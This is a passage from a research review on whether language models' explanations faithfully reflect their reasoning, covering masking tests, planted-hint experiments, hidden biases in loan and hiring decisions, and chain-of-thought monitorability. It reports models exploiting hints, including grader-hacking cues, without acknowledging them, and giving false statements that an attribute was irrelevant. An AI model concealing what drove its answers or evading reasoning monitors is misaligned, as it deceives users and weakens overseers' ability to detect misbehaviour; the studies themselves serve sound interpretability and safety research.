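A flip rate is meaningless for a model like this. Mistral's flip rates on e-SNLI were between 0% and 1% whether the words came from a prompt, attention, gradients, human annotators or a random draw. The prompted list's 1% does not show that the list is unfaithful, because a perfect list could not have scored higher.

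Masking the whole text is a useful check on the test, although it does not set a strict upper limit on how many labels masking can change. On FEVER, masking the whole text changed 1.7% of Mistral's labels, while masking the words selected using attention changed 15.7% and masking random words changed 12.2%. Partly masked text apparently disrupted the output more than fully masked text did.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) encountered a milder form of the problem in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. Their smallest model, Gemma-2B, labelled every fully masked food-recall notice "biological". It had given 30% of the original notices the same label, so masking everything could change at most 70% of its answers.

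Fayyaz and colleagues dealt with the problem by fine-tuning the open models on 5,000 labelled examples without human rationales. Masking everything then changed 57% to 81% of the e-SNLI labels. However, the new flip rates describe the fine-tuned models, not the originals.

### Flip rates after fine-tuning

The table gives the flip rates in per cent.

| Task and model | Prompted list | Attention | Plain gradient (saliency) | Input × gradient | Random words | Human-marked words | All words |
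|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16.3 | 43.7 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 7.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-2 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| FEVER, Llama-3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 | 29.7 |
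| MedicalBios, Mistral | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 85.0 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 72.6 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 | 73.2 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more faithful than prompting in every case, but their results show a consistent advantage mainly for the gradient methods. Input-times-gradient beats the prompted list in all nine comparisons, and the plain gradient does so in eight. Attention wins five, ties two and loses two. Prompting beats attention for Llama-2 on e-SNLI (33.0% against 31.3%) and for Llama-3 on MedicalBios (16.1% against 10.7%).

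Many of the gaps are small. Prompting beats attention twice, once by a net five sentence pairs out of 300 and once by six biographies. Input-times-gradient leads prompting by 13 to 25 points on e-SNLI, but on the other two tasks its lead is at most 13 texts, and in two cases only three.

On e-SNLI, the word lists that Mistral and Llama-3 gave when prompted did worse than random words, possibly because the random sets hid more of the text. Fayyaz and colleagues note that a model sometimes lists the wrong number of words, or words that are not in the text. They capped the number of masked words but could not make up for a short list. The result therefore need not mean that the models picked unusually unimportant words.

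Fine-tuning may also have made the models worse at producing lists, since it trained them only to output labels. On e-SNLI, the F1 agreement between Llama-3's lists and human rationales fell from 0.43 to 0.30, close to the 0.27 that random words score. Agreement for input-times-gradient on the same model rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Llama-2's lists hardly changed (0.46 to 0.44), and they were the only lists to beat random words and attention on e-SNLI. Some of the gradients' lead may therefore be a side effect of the fine-tuning that made the test usable.

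MedicalBios offers a way round this, because the original models already labelled 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly and masking everything changed most of their answers. The results before fine-tuning were split:

| Model, before fine-tuning | Prompted list | Attention | Best gradient method | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19.3 | 24.8 | 30.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
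| Llama-3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 4.5 |

With Llama-3, the prompted list clearly beat every attribution method. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found faithfulness to depend on the model and task because the models in those studies performed poorly. That may be part of the reason, but the result here also varied by model, even though all three models could do the task.

After fine-tuning, human-marked words had the highest or joint-highest flip rate in eight of the nine rows. A model could therefore do well on this test by guessing which words a person would choose, without access to its own reasons. GPT-4 Turbo's lists agreed with human rationales better than any other method's on all three datasets, with F1 scores of 0.53, 0.43 and 0.61. Without flip rates, these scores are evidence only that the lists are plausible.

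### Earlier tests of prompted lists

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT either scored every word from −1 to 1 or listed only the most important ones. They could not compute gradients for a closed model, so they compared these explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which removes one word at a time.

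No method was clearly best. When ChatGPT gave its label first and then scored the words, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for both its own scores and LIME's, and 0.20 for occlusion. LIME needed 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation on average, while ChatGPT wrote its scores along with its answer.

The test may have been too coarse to separate the methods, because good and bad explanations look alike when the output barely changes, as with the constant labels. Huang and colleagues could not get ChatGPT's probabilities through its programming interface, so they asked it to state its confidence, and it usually gave round numbers. It gave 0.9 for a sentence that praised a film as among the greatest family-oriented fantasy adventures ever, and still gave 0.8 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. When ChatGPT scored the words before giving its label, removing a single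 word left its confidence exactly the same for 82.6% of words.

Asking for explanations also seemed to make ChatGPT less accurate. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. With short word lists, the figures were 83% and 80%. Even when the list came after the label, ChatGPT received the request for it before answering. Asking in a later message avoids this. The test used 100 sentences, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

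Huang and colleagues studied one model and one task, so their result may not hold for others. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. They replaced the words the model had listed with a redaction marker and gave the text back to it in a new conversation, with "unknown" as a possible answer. They judged the list faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

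The results depended on the model and the task. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful lists for judging whether one text implies another and for simple questions about where someone is, but not for film reviews or questions about stories. Mistral, with a tenth as many parameters, did far better than any other model on film reviews. Rewording the request made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model, the only one on which this was tested.

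Madsen and colleagues evaluated only texts that the model had classified correctly, but this does not remove the constant-label problem. A model that always answers "entailment" correctly classifies every text with that label, so those texts stay in the evaluation. Offering "unknown" as an option helps more, because it gives the model a natural answer when the evidence is missing.

Their test does not limit the length of the list, however. In one example, the model had to decide whether a news item implied that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. It listed "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB", but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos". With all of these hidden, it answered "unknown", so the list passed despite the irrelevant names. Madsen and colleagues did not compare the lists with attention, gradients or random words, so their results show that faithfulness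 varies but not which method is best. The test also cannot check free-text explanations that don't identify particular words to hide.

### Newer and larger models

Randl and colleagues made a second direct comparison, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. After a model assessed a food-recall notice or an excerpt from a film review, they asked it in the same conversation which phrases had most influenced its assessment. They compared these phrases with the results of two internal methods, input-times-gradient and attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The internal methods were no more faithful than the prompted phrases. Words marked by humans also did well, and Randl and colleagues argue that the models' phrases are faithful because they imitate human judgement.

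*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Fayyaz and colleagues. Its revised version covers Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Brandl and Eberle found that when the models were prompted to list important words, the lists contained words they relied on, whereas input-times-gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. All four models scored at least 0.98 on English film-review sentences, so giving every sentence the same label cannot explain the result there. The models did much worse on detecting forced labour in news articles and on checking climate claims.

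Brandl and Eberle did not fine-tune their models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gradients consistently outperform prompted lists only in the fine-tuned models. For unmodified models that can already do the task, the evidence is mixed.

No work found from 2025 or 2026 repeats the full comparison on models with more than 12 billion parameters. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, still describe the faithfulness of models' self-explanations as an open question. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether training can improve these explanations.

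The closest evidence on model size comes from a different task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit a text as little as possible so that their own label would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When a model first had to name the key words behind its answer and then edit those, its edits matched human rationales better but changed its label less often, which made them less faithful by this measure.

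A successful edit is also weaker evidence than a successful word list, because a model can change the label by rewriting everything. Madsen and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 model to make a harsh review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It replaced almost the whole review with praise, and the edit counted as faithful. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a general trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small. Larger models may be better at writing a text that deserves the opposite label, so the trend with size does not show that they can identify which words decided their original answer.

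## Hidden hints and the reasons models give

If an explanation is a list of words from the input, researchers can test it by masking those words. Most explanations that models write cannot be tested this way. For example, if a model writes that a review's strong praise for the acting outweighs its complaint about the plot, no token in the review corresponds to "outweighs". Researchers therefore usually plant a cause, such as a hint about the answer, and check whether the model's stated reasons include it.

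### Before the answer or after it

An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused the answer. It may still be accurate, because the model can draw on the positions that produced the answer while writing the explanation. But it may equally be the explanation most people would give for that answer.

A chain of thought may or may not affect the answer. If the model writes "the complaint is mild and the praise is strong", but the probability of "positive" would have been 0.90 without those words, the reasoning may only justify an answer that was already settled.

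Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. These models write their reasoning, which users may never see, before a reply that may contain a shorter explanation. A user who reads only the reply can miss information in the reasoning.

### The hint experiment

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The researcher excludes the other 60 questions because the model doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect.

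The advantage of this design is that researchers don't need a full list of the model's true reasons, because they already know one cause, which they put there themselves.

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), some cues were patterns in the position of the answers in worked examples, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), researchers read 1,040 biased answers by hand and found almost no mention of the cause of the bias. GPT-3.5 mentioned a suggested answer in 4% of the cases where the suggestion had an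 effect.

Those were ordinary chat models. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on questions from the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

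### Twelve models, six hints

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. He used 498 questions, and all six hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints add text to the prompt. The table shows how often the models switched to the hinted answer, then the acknowledgement rate in per cent under two methods of judging the reasoning.

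| Hint | What the prompt adds | Switched answers | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
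| Unethical information | Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, models acknowledged social pressure less often than rule-breaking. But the professor hint moves from the second-lowest acknowledgement rate to the highest when a keyword search is used instead. The keyword search accepts any phrase such as "the professor said", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favours C, says it will check for itself, and then argues for C, the keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 might well not. The looser standard is enough for spotting suspicious prompts, but finding out why the model chose C requires the stricter one.

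The overall rate was 69.7% by the stricter standard, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge had a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. None of these has much to do with how DeepSeek-R1 reasons, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

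All of these hints point to wrong answers, which may also affect how often models acknowledge them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with helpful and harmful hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. People mostly want explanations of a model's ordinary, correct answers, which the usual hint experiment doesn't cover.

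Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared on average in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply need not mention a professor. Whatever its cause, the gap still matters to anyone who sees only the reply.

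### Influences nobody planted

A model might treat a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, differently from the ordinary details of a loan application. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints and looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot come from a consistent belief about the rivers. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

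A contradiction shows that the stated reasons leave something out, but not what. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for the missing factor automatically. They gave one language model 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and had it suggest attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a language model wrote two versions of every application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing it. The model under study decided on both versions.

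Only pairs in which the decision flips are informative. If an attribute doesn't matter, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it passed this test, corrected for the number of attributes tried, and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

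They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 such pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

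In hiring, the effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. All 22 unmentioned gender effects across the three tasks favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. These counts include several versions of the same attribute, such as gender signalled by a pronoun and by a first name, so the 43 effects are not all independent. The search also found influences that nobody had listed in advance, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

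The rewritten applications are the method's main weakness. A language model that changes a name may also change the tone, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for similar reasons. A third of the detected effects also had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. However, Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model they had secretly instructed to be biased. The method found 34 of 40 hidden biases, all in the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 biases that the model had stated openly.

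Their definition of a mention is generous, since it includes calling an attribute irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast did this often, writing in loan decisions that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which is one reason few of its influences counted as unmentioned. If the background did change the decision, such a statement is false, which is worse than not mentioning the background at all.

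### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A mention test looks for a known cause in the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead kept the question as it was and damaged the reasoning. Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of six for £4, and a model has to work out the price of 18 pens. It writes "18 pens are three packs. Three packs cost £12." A researcher can then try four things:

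- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after the first sentence and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** change "three packs" to "two packs", let the model continue, and see whether it answers £8.
- **Filler tokens:** replace all the reasoning with dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning without changing its meaning.

If the model answers £12 after each of the first three, it did not need the written steps. Paraphrasing instead checks whether the answer depends on the exact wording, not only on the meaning a reader would see.

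Lanham and colleagues found that how much models depended on their written reasoning varied considerably between tasks. Dependence was highest, by some margin, on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). They suggest that the models could do little on these tasks without writing the steps down. Dependence also varied with the capability of the model, which fits this explanation. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea to languages, arguing that models depend more on their written reasoning in languages with fewer resources, where they are presumably weaker.

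So these tests partly measure how hard the question was. A capable model may ignore damage to its written calculation because it can do the sum without it. The original calculation may still have accurately described how the model did the sum. Conversely, an answer can depend entirely on written reasoning that omits the hint that led to the answer.

#### Accuracy

The effect of a chain of thought on accuracy also depends on the task. It helps most with problems that take several steps the model cannot do at once, as in algebra and logic. On simple classification it may have no effect or lower accuracy. ChatGPT, for example, classified film-review sentences less accurately when Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues made it score the words first. Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy on hard problems. Young cites work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning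 up to a point and then fell.

Lanham and colleagues found no strong correlation across tasks between how much a chain of thought improves accuracy and how faithful it is. One possible reason is that a chain of thought can raise accuracy even if most answers don't depend on it. For example, it might correct 10 answers in 100 and be unnecessary for the other 90. These results come from 2023 models, which were much less capable than current ones.

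### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

When a chain of thought omits a hint, the rest of the reasoning isn't necessarily made up. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought can still be faithful, and applies Lanham and colleagues' filler test to the cases that fail the mention test. The model is given the hinted question again with its reasoning replaced by a single "...". If its answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

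This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning decorative, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. In the loan example, the argument about debt may well have produced the rejection, and the filler test might confirm it. The applicant would still want to know why the same debt counted for less in the other application, and the reasoning doesn't explain that.

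Someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour doesn't need its reasoning to list every influence, as long as it often reveals the ones that matter. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chains of thought of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. A complicated plan may need written steps, as a long calculation does, so it is harder to leave out of the reasoning than a reaction to somebody's name.

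That argument relies on models needing written reasoning, and they need it less as they improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training choices affect how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version before later training stages, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring through the chain of thought will get harder as models become more intelligent.

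draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes together with more ability to work without written reasoning. Lower perplexity is what developers aim for in the first stage of training, so they can't easily avoid the side effect. The 2025 and 2026 figures for acknowledging hints may therefore be out of date for the newest models, and nobody can tell from these proxies alone in which direction or by how much.

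### Consistency or causes?

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to test natural-language explanations besides hints and damaged reasoning. This table lists them alongside the tests above.

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a hint that changes the answer | The reasons mention the hint |
| Edited input | Changes the text until the answer changes, then asks why | The new explanation mentions the edit |
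| Damaged reasoning | Cuts, alters or replaces the chain of thought | The answer changes |
| Attribution agreement | Computes attributions for the answer and for the explanation | The two sets of scores are similar |
| Unlearning | Removes the knowledge in a reasoning step from the model's parameters | The answer changes |

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), as reported in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), object that existing tests of this kind can be understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. A model could pass the edited-input test by identifying which word looks decisive, as an outside reader would. Attribution agreement does use the model's internals, but similar scores only mean that the same tokens influenced both the answer and the explanation. A model might attend to "superb" both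 when it answers and when it explains its answer, and still give a false account of the word's role.

#### Comparing explanations with the model's internals

Bhan and colleagues tried to address this objection. They studied explanations that models write after answering, starting with two-step questions. To complete "The country of origin of the director of *Persona* is...", a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. After the model had answered and explained itself, a second model extracted the director's name from the explanation. The researchers then applied Patchscopes, which translates a model's internal numbers into words, to the numbers the first model had computed while processing the question. If the translation contained the same name, they counted the explanation as faithful.

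For classification, they worked with concepts such as "business". They found the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, then subtracted that direction and measured how the label's probability changed. The score is the share of concepts in the explanation that affect the label. If an explanation names two concepts and only one affects the label, it scores 0.5.

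The table gives the results in per cent. Ledgar is a dataset of legal texts.

| Model | Two-step questions answered correctly | Faithfulness, right / wrong answers | AG News, right / wrong | Ledgar, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7.1 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 54.6 / 65.1 | 58.9 / 40.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 16.6 | 60.8 / 55.0 | 96.0 / 92.3 | 56.0 / 58.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 22.3 | 68.8 / 60.2 | 74.0 / 72.4 | 53.0 / 31.6 |
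| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 51.1 / 32.6 | 86.6 / 84.1 | 94.8 / 84.4 |

Explanations of right answers were more faithful than explanations of wrong ones in nine of the 12 comparisons. For right answers, faithfulness rose with the size of the Gemma model on the two-step questions but fell slightly on the legal texts, so these results don't show that larger models generally give more faithful explanations.

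Even when the models got the two-step answer right, Patchscopes found the correct intermediate name in their internal numbers only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may have used a shortcut from *Persona* straight to Sweden, as Bhan and colleagues suggest, or Patchscopes may have missed a name that was there. In the second case, a faithful explanation would count as unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation could also count as faithful, because finding "Bergman" in the internal numbers does not prove that the model used it. The classification test is stronger here because it intervenes and measures the effect.

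NeuroFaith checks whether the factors named in an explanation affected the model's decision, while the hint experiment checks whether the explanation mentions a factor that did. A good score on one is therefore little evidence of a good score on the other. If Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision depended on both debt and religion, an explanation that named only debt would get a perfect score from NeuroFaith and fail the mention test.

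### Chance, wording and disagreeing metrics

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer. Young reduced this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but ran each combination of question and hint only once. Some of the "influenced" answers may therefore have switched for reasons other than the hint.

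His sixth hint gives a rough idea of how many switches are accidental. It adds no text and only moves the target to first place among the options. Models then switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. If as many of the 650 switches after a consistency hint were accidental, the models had nothing to acknowledge in those cases, and the real acknowledgement rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the rate for unethical information only from 79% to 84%, because that hint changed far more answers. The measurement is therefore least reliable for weak hints, which models also seem to hide most.

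Arcuschin and colleagues accounted for chance by using many applications instead of many runs. When they repeated the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, a gender effect appeared in all five runs and an English proficiency effect in four, and no run contradicted another. Such an influence is therefore a fairly reliable finding about the model, even if the flip in any single application might not happen again.

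The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of model. In related work on the same 10,276 switched answers, Young found that three ways of judging acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For the professor hint, agreement between judges was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. He notes that Parcalabescu and Frank also got different results from different tests on the same data.

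Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined the tests themselves and, according to Arcuschin and colleagues, found that continuous measures were generally better than yes-or-no measures at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Like the flip rate, a yes-or-no test ignores any fall in probability that leaves the answer unchanged. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that Zaman and Srivastava also found that filler tokens give more reliable results when they do not repeat. Bhan and colleagues extended their method to compare NeuroFaith with the edited-input test and attribution agreement. NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings, a modest lead for a test that requires access to the model's internals.

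### Can a model state its general rule?

The explanations discussed so far each cover a single answer. One could also ask a model how it decides in general, for example how much weight it gives to ceiling height when it compares flats. Researchers can check this kind of global explanation against many decisions.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker preferred the option with the higher total:

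total = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value of the attribute)

If ceiling height has a weight of +60 and floor area −20, a flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 30 − 18 = 12. A flat with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 18 − 2 = 16, so on these two attributes Macbeth prefers the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. Random weights are useful because they can't be guessed from common sense, since half of them run against ordinary preferences.

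Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without showing it the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices by the model to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it to report its weights without making a choice, so that it could not infer them from choices it had made in the same conversation. They averaged its reports over 10 prompts per decision-maker, which reduces the effect of any one wording.

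| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned models clearly had some information about their own weights that the originals lacked. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The actual weights are themselves estimated from 50 choices per decision-maker, so even a perfect report would not reach a correlation of 1.

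The further training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are harder to interpret than the ones in the table because a model's untrained preferences probably resemble common sense, so it could report many of them correctly by describing what most people would want.

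Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose as if ceiling height mattered may also train it to say that ceiling height matters. For a user who only wants accurate reports, the mechanism makes little difference as long as the reports match the choices. It matters a great deal if later training changes the choices but not the reports, a case their experiments did not test. The rules were also simple weighted sums of five listed attributes. Claude Sonnet 4's treatment of religion in loan applications, by contrast, was not listed until a search found it, and users will not ask about the weight of an influence they don't suspect.

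## Training with human-marked words: the ER-TEST experiments

Explanation regularisation (ER) tries to correct a model that relies on the wrong words by training it on human rationales. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran the main early test of ER on language models in *ER-TEST*. Accuracy on the training source barely changed, while accuracy on other sources often rose. But they trained each model only three times, and some of the largest gains are less certain than they look.

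### The 2017 version

The modern form of the method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People mark the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the model's gradient there:

loss = usual loss for wrong labels + λ × sum over the marked parts of (slope)²

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a decisive input can have a slope near zero, and nobody knows in advance how large its slope should be.

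One test of the penalty used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on digits without squares, and penalising its gradient inside the squares raised its test score to that level.

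Developers can't choose λ here in the usual way, by trying several values on held-out data, because held-out data from the same source contains the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size. If λ is far too large, the network doesn't learn from the labels, and its predictions are no better than chance.

By 2019, as *Interpretations are Useful* (2019) notes, researchers had extended the idea to gradient-based attributions in language models.

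### One training step with three penalties

The versions for text usually compare a model's attributions with a complete human rationale:

loss = task loss + λ × mismatch between attributions and rationale

The rationale is 1 for each marked word and 0 for the rest. Suppose annotators marked "acting" and "superb" in "The acting is superb", and the model's attributions, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8.

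- **Squared error** averages the squared differences: (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.225.
- **Absolute error** averages the plain differences: (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.40.
- **The ranking penalty** only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one. It divides each marked word's score by the highest unmarked score, subtracts 1, and squares the result if it is negative. "Superb" passes, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. "Acting" adds (0.3 / 0.6 − 1)² = 0.25.

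If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, the task loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.330, 0.505 or 0.355.

Training lowers this total by adjusting the model's parameters, which changes the attributions indirectly. In a simplified version, one step would move each attribution directly, by 0.1 times the slope of the penalty.

| Word | Human mark | Before | After squared error | After absolute error | After ranking penalty |
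|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| acting | 1 | 0.300 | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.467 |
| is | 0 | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.517 |
| superb | 1 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.800 |

Squared error pushes a word's score hardest where the mismatch is largest, while absolute error pushes every word's score equally. The ranking penalty changes only the scores of the two words that are in the wrong order, and it drops to zero as soon as "acting" scores higher than "is". Squared and absolute error keep pushing until every score is 0 or 1, unless the task loss pushes the other way.

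Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced the ranking penalty in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* so that they could train on words marked automatically from a word list. In their example, a reviewer calls a film painful to watch but says patient viewers will be rewarded with riveting performances. The list marked "Painful" and "riveting". An expert gave "Painful" an importance of only 0.1, and gave 0.7 to "but", which the list had missed.

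Squared error would push the importance of "but" towards zero. The ranking penalty lets the word keep some importance, but still requires "Painful" to rank above it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second correction, which applies the penalty less often as the marked words' combined share of the importance grows. Once "riveting" has a large share, the penalty rarely changes the importance of "Painful".

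### Why a gradient penalty takes more computation

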